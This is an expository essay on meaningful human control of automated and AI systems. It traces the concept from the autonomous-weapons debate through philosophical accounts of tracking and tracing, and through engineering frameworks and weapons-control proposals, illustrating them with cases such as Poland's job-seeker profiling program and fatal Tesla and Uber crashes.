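# Meaningful human control of AI systems, and how human-in-the-loop oversight fails

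## Where the idea of meaningful human control came from

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should have enough influence over what an automated system does to prevent harm and to make it fair to hold somebody responsible for the outcome. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where a British campaign group brought it into use in 2013. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, medicine, public administration and AI systems in general, but they still disagree about exactly what it requires.

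When an official approves a program's recommendation without knowing how the program arrived at it, and with a long queue of other cases waiting, a human has made the decision only formally. Poland's public employment service worked in roughly this way between 2014 and 2019. A program sorted job seekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support each person got. Client advisors had the authority to override the program. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why that authority had so little effect. The advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the program presented its results in a form that made them hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

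The advisors had the formal power to reject the program's results, but they lacked an understanding of the program, time to think and, in some offices, permission to disagree. If the program misjudged a job seeker, it would seem unfair to put the whole blame on the advisor who let the result through. Most writers on meaningful human control try to work out which of the things the advisors lacked matter, and how much of each is enough.

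### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, launched the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy. It published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). A defence minister had told parliament that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system properly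 weighed the principles of the law of war.

Both statements can be true if "human control" means little enough. Article 36 pointed out that somebody will always set certain parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control alone rules out nothing. The group therefore added the word "meaningful". It called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and named some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object came up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon in that place. A human operator has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for what follows. An attack may include several targets, but in Article 36's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon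 carries out several attacks that each call for fresh consideration.

People had talked about "human control" over weapons before this. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds the words in a 2012 US directive and in earlier statements by robotics experts, and credits Article 36 with adding "meaningful".

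The reasoning got its standard form three years later, in a briefing for UN delegates. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the demand on two premises. First, people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force "without any human control whatsoever". Second, some forms of human control are not enough. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. The official with the "approve" button is in the same position. If both premises hold, some human control is necessary and it has to reach some threshold. "Meaningful" names that threshold, but the premises do not specify where it lies.

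Roff and Moyes left that open on purpose because they thought governments would have to draw the line politically. They did say that people have more control over a technology when it is predictable, reliable and transparent, when the user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting, when someone acts in time and there is a way to intervene in time, and when identifiable people will have to answer for the result. Much of this happens long before or after firing, in design, training and later investigation. A background paper by Article 36 (2016) for the same meeting argues that in equally complex surroundings, control shrinks as a weapon operates over a wider area or for a longer time, because the commander can foresee less of what it will encounter. A commander could therefore launch a weapon with full understanding and lose control of it hours later,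 even though nothing has malfunctioned.

Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until somebody specified the control they required. That seems right about the adjective, and UNIDIR adds that the law of war already relies on undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". But specifying the control is difficult. UNIDIR found people using the phrase for three different demands: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets) and over individual attacks. It also cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing weapons that nobody objects to would fail one of the minimum standards participants proposed at a UN meeting in May 2014.

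### Why governments took up the phrase and not the ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Most governments did not support one, but they were much more willing to talk about human control. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) reviewed the positions of the 97 countries that had publicly stated their views since 2013. Thirty had called for a ban, while the vast majority regarded human decision-making, control or judgment as critical to whether a weapon is acceptable and legal. Denmark declared that "all use of force must remain under meaningful human control" but did not support a ban. Germany, Ireland and the Czech Republic also used the phrase without backing negotiations on a ban treaty.

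Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, offer three explanations for this. First, requiring control allows some autonomous functions in weapons, provided that people can still control them, whereas a ban asks a government to give up a whole class of technology in advance. Second, the idea is easy to grasp without technical knowledge, so it gave diplomats what UNIDIR called "a common language for discussion". Third, diplomats could discuss what people ought to be able to do without specifying the kind of machine, which let them avoid the old and apparently hopeless dispute over how to define "automation" and "autonomy".

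The phrase is loose enough to serve governments on both sides of the dispute over autonomous weapons, so their shared use of it is weak evidence that they agree. Austria, Brazil and Chile used it in 2018 to propose a binding treaty, while India worried that it might end up legitimising the weapons. Governments still disagreed in November 2026, when UN talks again produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

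### In, on and out of the loop

Another vocabulary for the human role already existed, and it is still more common. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used it to classify robotic weapons, but the terms fit any automated system.

With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision or run of the system. For example, the British government says the weapons on its Reaper drones fire only on commands from the flight crew. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in, like the driver of a car on autopilot. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene. A sea mine operates this way once the navy that laid it has left. UNIDIR mentions a type already in service, the encapsulated torpedo mine, that operates without human approval of the specific target.

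Official usage does not exactly match these terms. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) compared them with the US directive of 2012 and found that the Pentagon uses "autonomous weapon system" for any weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether or not a human supervises it.

The loop terms describe where a person stands in relation to a system more than what the person can do there. On 1 March 2019 Jeremy Banner switched on his Tesla's autopilot on a county road in Florida. About ten seconds later a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road ahead, and the car went under the trailer at full speed, killing him. TU Delft's interview *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) begins with this crash. Banner was on the loop, but David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction at Delft, remarks in the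 interview that in many accidents with partly automated cars the human could not realistically have intervened in time. Human Rights Watch had seen the same difficulty in weapons. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a difference, and it quoted a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons but warned against an operator who is "merely a rubber stamp".

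The term "meaningful human control" is meant to describe the quality of a person's involvement, which terms like "human in the loop" leave out. Three other terms are part of the same discussion.

A decision-support system recommends or scores while a person formally decides. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using one that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the score. Such a system has a human in the loop by design, but the EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if operators accept the output mainly because the machine produced it. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's advice treat that system as if it were acting on its own.

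Human oversight, the term used in the EU's AI Act, means monitoring a system in use to prevent or correct harm. It covers people in the loop as well as people on the loop. A responsibility gap occurs when harm is caused through a machine and no person can fairly be held responsible. Oversight is mostly meant to stop harm, but meaningful human control is also supposed to ensure that someone can answer for harm that has already occurred. Having both aims is much of why it is so hard to define.

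### The handbook of 2024

By the early 2020s the phrase had spread well beyond weapons, and the literature on it was scattered across several disciplines. The first handbook on the subject, *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Mecacci, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), has separate parts for philosophy and ethics, law and governance, and design and engineering, and a last part for work that spans them. Its chapters cover applications in automated transport, recommender and decision-support systems, medical and care robots, and the military. The introduction, which the six editors wrote together, is the text by Abbink and colleagues that explained why governments liked the phrase.

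This introduction to an edited book offers a set of distinctions that are useful whichever definition of meaningful human control one prefers, but it does not choose a definition. The editors say that they do not want to unify the debate or settle on one notion, and that what the phrase precisely entails "remains an open question". Two of them, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, had published a philosophical definition in 2018, based on the idea that a system should respond to human reasons, but the introduction does not treat it as the official answer.

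Abbink and colleagues begin with three things that make control difficult. The first is speed. A system can take in more data, and act on it faster, than a person can follow, so a driver may have no time to take over and a drone pilot may have to rely on a recommendation in a split second. The second is opacity. Even the designers of a deep neural network often cannot fully understand how it reaches an output, which makes errors hard to foresee and hides who contributed to them. The third is the number of parties involved. An automated car has to suit traffic law, the manufacturer's internal rules, drivers' real abilities and any duty to reduce accidents, and different people are responsible for each. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a clear explanation of the car's behaviour would not help a driver who has a second or two to react, and extra time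 is of little use to a clerk who cannot tell what a score is based on.

The introduction also separates two ideals that the phrase "meaningful human control" combines. The first is moral and concerns individuals. People working within a complex technical system should keep control of, and responsibility for, their own part in it. Abbink and colleagues trace this ideal to the old philosophical problem of how anybody can be responsible for an action if physical laws, genes or upbringing determined it. The second ideal is political. Society should keep some say over how technology develops. This ideal opposes technological determinism, the view that technology is the main force shaping social life and that individual goodwill changes little. A system can meet one ideal without meeting the other. A drone crew might have complete command of a weapon that their fellow citizens never had a chance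 to accept or reject. A parliament might regulate a benefits system in detail but leave the clerks who run it with no influence over any single case.

The most important distinction for judging real arrangements is between two functions of control, which Abbink and colleagues take from the law. Being in control gives a person duties beforehand and makes them answerable afterwards. Applied to AI, this means human control should work as a fail-safe, with somebody in a position to prevent the machine's harmful mistakes, and should also provide fair grounds for holding someone to account if a wrong occurs. An arrangement can do one without the other. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car did not brake in time, and the operator, who according to the EDPS was watching a television show on her phone, did not intervene. Her presence did not work as a fail-safe, but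 it did provide someone to hold liable. Abbink and colleagues note that the trial found only the operator liable, although US safety investigators named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause.

Abbink and colleagues argue that the law cannot simply declare an operator to be in control so that somebody always answers for the harm. Lawyers normally establish whether a person was in control by some independent criterion, and only then attach consequences to it. Stipulating control in order to have someone to blame would reverse that order. A manufacturer, for example, does not give its drivers control by declaring them responsible at all times. Abbink and colleagues do allow that legal principles can influence which criterion a court or legislature picks for a new field.

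The handbook's editors warn that more human control is not always better, and write that human control "should not be overrated". A machine can be faster and more accurate than a person, and it lacks certain human weaknesses. A self-driving car, for example, cannot be drunk. If self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, someone who judges by consequences may conclude that people have a duty to let the cars drive. Someone who thinks that certain decisions about people's rights, or relationships such as nursing care, require a human agent may object even if the machine gets better results. Ezio Di Nucci devotes a chapter of the handbook to whether there can be too much control.

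The two functions can also conflict here. Suppose a machine errs less often than the person who supervises it, and the person's interventions make things worse on average. Preventing harm is then a reason to remove the override, while having somebody who can fairly answer for the outcome is a reason to keep it. Abbink and colleagues ask for a balance suited to each context but offer no formula for finding it.

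## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Two of the handbook's editors, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, had proposed an exact definition six years before it came out, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They judge control by what a system's behaviour responds to and by who understands the system. Whether a person sits at the controls matters much less. A car can be under meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel, and having an alert driver doesn't guarantee such control.

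Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from the philosophy of free will, which studies what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to act independently of causes such as genes and upbringing. Others, called compatibilists, think a person can be responsible even for an action that has a complete causal explanation, provided it came about in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism partly because it allows people to remain responsible for decisions they hand to machines. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might seem to end human responsibility for it.

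### Guidance control

They chose the compatibilist theory that John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mental process that led to the action was their own and was moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead them to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it.

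Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. We excuse them because their decision process does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person's process may respond smoothly to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. To make a decision process their own, people have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them as a result, and they need good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this standard and remains responsible for the result.

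Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act, in line with philosophers who think the mind extends into tools and surroundings. On this view, Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and devices.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition extends responsiveness to reasons to the whole system. To be under meaningful human control, the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the final effects.

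"Responsive" has a precise sense here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan watches Federer win match point at Wimbledon and concludes that he is the champion. He is, but rain had interrupted play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Knowledge has to follow the facts across situations that might have occurred. For a military system that reports whether children are present at a target, this gives two requirements:

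- If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.
- If children were present, the system would report that they were.

The system also has to respond to the moral reasons of the people using it, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. A weapon could identify everything around it correctly and still fail this condition if it did not adjust to what its users had reason to do.

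A system can perform well in familiar situations without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that sorted pictures of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A system like this may be useful for years and then fail when the conditions it relies on change.

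The tracing condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the agent's own. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there has to be at least one who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

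The same person has to meet both conditions. Fischer and Ravizza require the same of someone who owns a decision, except that here the decision is made through a machine.

A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea of "tracing" from one person at two times to several people. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let the pilot do what the situation demands. If the pilot could have made this check but neglected it, responsibility for a later collision can be traced to that neglect. If the fault lay in the design or maintenance and the pilot could not have discovered it, responsibility may be traced to the people who did that work. Designers also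 owe users a system that they can inspect without undue difficulty.

### From braking now to arriving safely

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons a system should respond to, and a driver has many at once. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) addresses this problem for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving.

They start from a traffic psychology model that divides driving into planning a trip, carrying out manoeuvres, and operating the steering and pedals. The model helps divide tasks between driver and car, but they find its standard for control too low. A car could count as under the driver's control merely because it was heading for the right destination, even if the driver did not understand how it was getting there. The model also treats human and artificial controllers alike, although only a human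 can be held responsible.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore draw on a familiar point in the philosophy of action, that one movement can have many correct explanations. A car steers right because its driver wants to leave the highway, and also because she wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. They arrange such reasons on a "proximity scale". Near reasons, like the intention to brake now, are simple and usually close in time to what the car does. Distant reasons, like the plan to travel safely, are more general and affect the car through nearer ones. Norms and values, which often belong to lawmakers or to society as a whole, are the most distant. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a steering command sent from Earth to a vehicle on Mars would still be the nearest reason for its turn, even if the vehicle obeyed about 14 minutes late.

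Their main example is a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road after its sensors failed to recognise it. The driver was supposed to stay alert and be ready to take over at any time, and Tesla said that he ignored several warnings.

If only near reasons count, the car tracked its driver well. It would slow down when he braked and return control when he touched the wheel. But he also had a more distant reason, to reach his destination alive. The car failed to serve that reason because it did not detect the lorry or the fact that he was in no state to step in. A differently designed car could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane once he failed to respond to its requests. His wish to leave the driving to the car conflicted with his wish to arrive safely, and the car could not detect this.

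Tracing was doubtful too. The driver may have had too little training or experience to know the car's limits, or his own limits as its supervisor, and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about his responsibility. A manufacturer may know its system's limits but pass responsibility to drivers in the terms and conditions. If drivers accept that responsibility while overestimating the car, tracing fails because nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for it.

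Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. A car that notices an unresponsive driver and stops safely is more automated than the 2016 Tesla, and it responds to more of what the driver wanted. I think this is right given their definition, but only if the driver's general plan counts for more than the fact that the driver isn't moving the pedals.

They suggest two rules to show how a designer might use the scale. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, and it responds to the nearest of those that remain. In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home through dense fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves around it because driving straight on would defeat her plan to get home safely. In the other, John sees the wreck and wants to drive past. His car overrides the accelerator, pulls over,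 calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help, because the duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

The rules favour safety and social norms over the driver's freedom, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge, and other rules could favour the driver. Distance is also a poor guide to a reason's merit. A foolish regulation is more distant than a driver's sensible decision to depart from it, so a car following these rules could enforce the regulation. The scale helps a designer list and sort reasons, but somebody still has to decide which should take priority.

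### Three hard cases

Having a human in the loop is not sufficient for control. An operator may watch a system closely and be able to stop it at any time, but not understand how it works or when it is likely to fail. This operator is in or on the loop but does not satisfy the tracing condition. Someone else might, such as an engineer who knows the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Often, however, the understanding and the responsibility belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though many people are involved and all of them mean well. The Polish client advisors who could override a program they were poorly equipped to check were in a similar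 position.

Meaningful human control does not require a human in the loop. Suppose an automated shuttle cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, but runs in a separate lane where it never meets any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept changes to the road as a way of satisfying the tracking condition, since the condition applies to the whole arrangement and not just to the vehicle. If the shuttle reliably follows society's reasons in that lane, and an engineer or official understands both the shuttle and their own responsibility for it, then it is under meaningful human control with nobody on board or watching a screen. Without such an engineer or official, it would fail the tracing condition however well it behaved.

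Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that commanders can exercise control before an attack, when they decide where and how to use a weapon. They therefore reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a human must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how well it resists tampering and whether the staff could switch it off in time. A rule that makes the commander responsible for these judgments does not give the commander the ability to make them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

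The most awkward case is a system that obeys its user against everybody else's reasons. Suppose a commander uses a weapon in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, knowing that the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this case satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands the weapon and is plainly culpable. They say that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but does not guarantee it.

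That verdict makes sense if the purpose of control is to identify who is responsible. It fits less well with the other purpose, preventing harm, since the commander's excellent control does not protect the people harmed by the attack. The user of John's car also wants to act against other people's legitimate interests, but in that case the designers let those interests prevail. Both systems can count as tracking the relevant reasons, but only because we take the commander's reasons as the relevant ones in the attack and the accident victims' reasons as the relevant ones in the traffic case.

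### Whose reasons count

The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to an operator, a designer, a lawmaker or a whole society. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a given system satisfies it. An automated car should probably follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's eccentric reading of them. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot should.

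Critics may find this evasive. A company could declare its own reasons to be the relevant ones and then claim that its product is under meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see a similar danger of arbitrary design choices. They offer the proximity scale as a common framework for identifying the candidates, but leave the choice between them to reasonable people and policymakers. This reply seems acceptable to me as long as users of the theory state their choice openly. "Under meaningful human control" is an incomplete description, like "fast enough", until someone says whose reasons the system follows and in which situations.

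A difficulty also arises even when everyone agrees on whose reasons count. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) uses decision theory to argue that reasons sometimes don't determine what to do, and that this creates problems for both tracking and tracing. An employer might value both originality and reliability but have no common measure for comparing a highly original applicant with a highly reliable one. If a program picks the original applicant, it is hard to say whether it tracked the employer's reasons, because those reasons supported either choice.

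### Is tracking a form of control?

One might object that a machine can respond to the right reasons, and so behave well, without being under human control. A conscientious colleague responds to the moral reasons that matter to everyone else in the office, but we would not say that the office controls her.

One reply is that tracking concerns what would happen if our reasons changed. The machine's behaviour would change with them, whereas the colleague's might not. Whether this reply works depends on what a "reason" is, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the theory ambiguous on this point.

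A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts. On a standard view, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative reasons because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. An addict who takes a drug has a motivating reason, an overwhelming desire for it, but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

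The distinction matters to engineers, who must decide whether to build a machine that follows what users intend or what they have good reason to do. In the case of the unlawful attack, the commander wants to attack but has strong normative reasons not to, so on Veluwenkamp's reading the weapon would presumably fail the tracking condition after all.

However, the change creates a new problem, which Veluwenkamp sets out in three premises. A theory of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm. Defenders of the theory say that tracking is important for identifying who is responsible, since the people whose reasons a system follows control it. But if all normative reasons are "agent-neutral", tracking cannot help identify who is responsible.

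A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to everyone in the same circumstances, regardless of who they are. The happiness a visit would produce is an agent-neutral reason to make it. The fact that the person visited is *my* mother is an agent-relative reason, since it refers back to me. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the operator of an automated car has no moral reasons that the designer lacks, and finding that the car follows those reasons does not identify either of them as the one in control.

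A defender of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but would then have to reject classical utilitarianism and many related views. Returning to motivating reasons would avoid this problem, because mental states always belong to somebody, but the theory would lose the support it drew from Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and to keep tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves. Alasti, in *Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, similarly proposes that the responsibility gap closes if, at some point in the system's history, a human accepted the reasons it acts on as their own.

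I find Veluwenkamp's solution the most convincing, and it requires little change to the original theory, since the tracing condition already identifies a person. But accepting it means granting much of the objection about the colleague. Normative reasons don't change just because people change their minds, so a machine that followed them perfectly might ignore what people want. On this reading, tracking looks a lot like good behaviour, and the human control has to come from tracing.

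How much it matters whether tracking counts as control depends on why we want control, a question Sven Nyholm takes up in a chapter on automated mobility in the handbook edited by Mecacci and colleagues. Nyholm's earlier *A new control problem?* (2022) questions the assumption that more control over AI is always better, arguing that complete control becomes more problematic the more a robot resembles a human being. If we want control of a car only because we want safe roads, it may not matter much whether tracking counts as control. But if we also want people to have the final say, good behaviour by the car isn't enough.

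### Can anyone measure it?

The tracking condition is at least partly testable. Following Nozick's conditionals, a tester can change one feature that ought to matter and see whether the behaviour changes, then change one that ought not to matter and see whether the behaviour stays the same. A photograph of a husky in snow would have exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. But no tester can try every situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Testers also have to decide first whose reasons count.

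A related worry is that machines are not clever enough to recognise human reasons at all. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the machine doesn't have to do so by itself. People within the larger system can recognise some of those reasons, and designers can build reasons into roads, signs and rules.

Researchers have tried to score tracing. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "cascade model" for automated driving that Calvert and others published in 2024. The model divides the driving system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The scores can be used to compare two designs, or the same design before and after driver training. But they can't be more reliable than the judgements behind them. One of these is whether a person appreciates their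 own responsibility, which is difficult to observe before something goes wrong.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. This suits engineers, who can improve a system without deciding whether it meets a threshold, but is less helpful to a regulator who has to approve or reject the system.

### Four properties an engineer can check

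Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties that designers can work with. One of their examples is a hiring program that scores recorded video interviews based on applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The program was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance ratings. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

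The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stay within it. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought or ought not to operate. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use. If the domain is written down, an engineer can check whether the system leaves it and can add technical limits, such as a geographical boundary. For the hiring program, the domain would have to cover both the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves. Some moral boundaries will remain unclear, so people have to be able to decide that a particular use is unacceptable.

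The people and the AI should also have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. Engineers can look for mismatches, the most dangerous of which, in a car, is the driver believing the car is in control while the car is relying on the driver. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the program may all represent "creativity" or "teamwork" differently.

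Another of the four properties is that people should not have more authority over a system than they have the ability to exercise, or more responsibility than authority. This is perhaps the most practical of the four, because an engineer can check each human role for violations. A driver with full authority to take over lacks the ability if the car's warning comes at the last second. A manager with the final say over hiring is hardly better off if she signs the program's list without assessing anyone herself.

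Finally, what the AI does should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone making a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to trace what the system caused back to the human decisions that led to it. An engineer can test this by picking an outcome, such as a rejected applicant, and trying to follow the records back to whoever chose the training data and the pass mark. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is probably stricter than the original tracing condition, but they think nobody could inspect tracing without it.

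They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and each is a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four to some extent may still fall short. How much is enough depends on the setting, and they give no general threshold.

### Looking beyond the operator

The four properties mainly concern a system and the people around it. Calvert wants a framework that works in any field and also covers people further away. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with related concepts, derived working principles and built the framework from them. The framework divides an autonomous system into components and subsystems and matches them with people, organisations and processes at different distances from the technology, much as the proximity scale arranges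 reasons by distance.

Treating control as responsiveness to human reasons lets an engineer check who can influence each part of a system and whether anyone has been left out. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons because it concentrates on the operator, although many other people can affect what the weapon does. In automated driving, designers and regulators exert control from a distance by updating the vehicle and its rules, while drivers exert it directly and improve with training. If an accident shows that drivers cannot take over in time, an engineer can therefore look for a remedy in the vehicle's design or its rules as well as in the driver's training.

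*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents a bow-tie-shaped map that extends from a single human-machine system to organisations, societies and the global environment. It shows how control relates to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. The model is more of a map than a test, and an engineer can use it to ask whether a sensible arrangement at one level causes trouble at another. For instance, an operator may have the skill and authority to stop a machine but work for an organisation that punishes delays.

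## Human control over weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can control a weapon by deciding well where and how to use it, without approving each attack. Governments and campaigners have argued about this at the UN for more than ten years. If good planning counts as control, a military can use weapons that would be ruled out if its staff had to approve every strike.

### Approving, limiting and aborting

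A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. An army using one to hunt air-defence radars could make it send a picture of each radar to an operator and wait for approval. The army could instead let the munition attack by itself, but only radars, only inside a ten-kilometre square and only for the next hour. Or it could have someone watch the munition who can call it off.

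An army can combine these forms of control, and each fails in different conditions. Approval puts a person's judgment close to the moment of impact, but it needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and it does little good if the operator has dozens of pictures to review. Limits set beforehand still hold when the link is down, but they depend on a forecast of what will be in the area. If an ambulance parks next to the radar forty minutes into the hour, the limits won't protect it. An operator with the power to abort might save it, if someone notices the ambulance in time and the link works.

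The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions. It does not specify how long before impact a human must make these judgments, but it does require people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They cannot do so with a weapon they cannot recall. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it is in the air for only a minute or two, while a loitering munition may be there for hours.

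### What each side asks for

Article 36 wants control over individual attacks, and its 2016 background paper probably gives the best argument for this. The law attaches its duties to "an attack" but doesn't define how large an attack can be. If a commander can launch a weapon for a day and call everything it does one attack, he or she makes one legal judgment instead of, say, twenty. This would break no rule, but people would be applying the law to much less of what happens.

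Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and for limits on all others. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the latest talks, the ICRC's delegate says that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

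The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and radars. These are military objectives wherever they are, so their status is much less likely to change between a commander's decision and the strike. A house becomes a military objective when soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave. A commander who correctly judges the house to be a target, then sends a weapon that arrives two hours later, may still hit a civilian home.

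In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons. They argue that human control should serve three purposes. The person should be a fail-safe who helps prevent unlawful attacks. The person's role should meet the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if something goes wrong. And a moral agent, which a machine is not, should make any decision that affects people's lives, bodies and property.

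How much human control is needed depends on the weapon and its use. A person may choose the target, choose from a list a program has drawn up, approve a target the program has selected, or have a short time to veto it. At the loosest level, the program attacks without any human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter levels by default. States could allow a looser level only for uses they had listed in an international agreement because they were all convinced that it would still serve all three purposes of human control. Shooting down incoming missiles is an obvious candidate.

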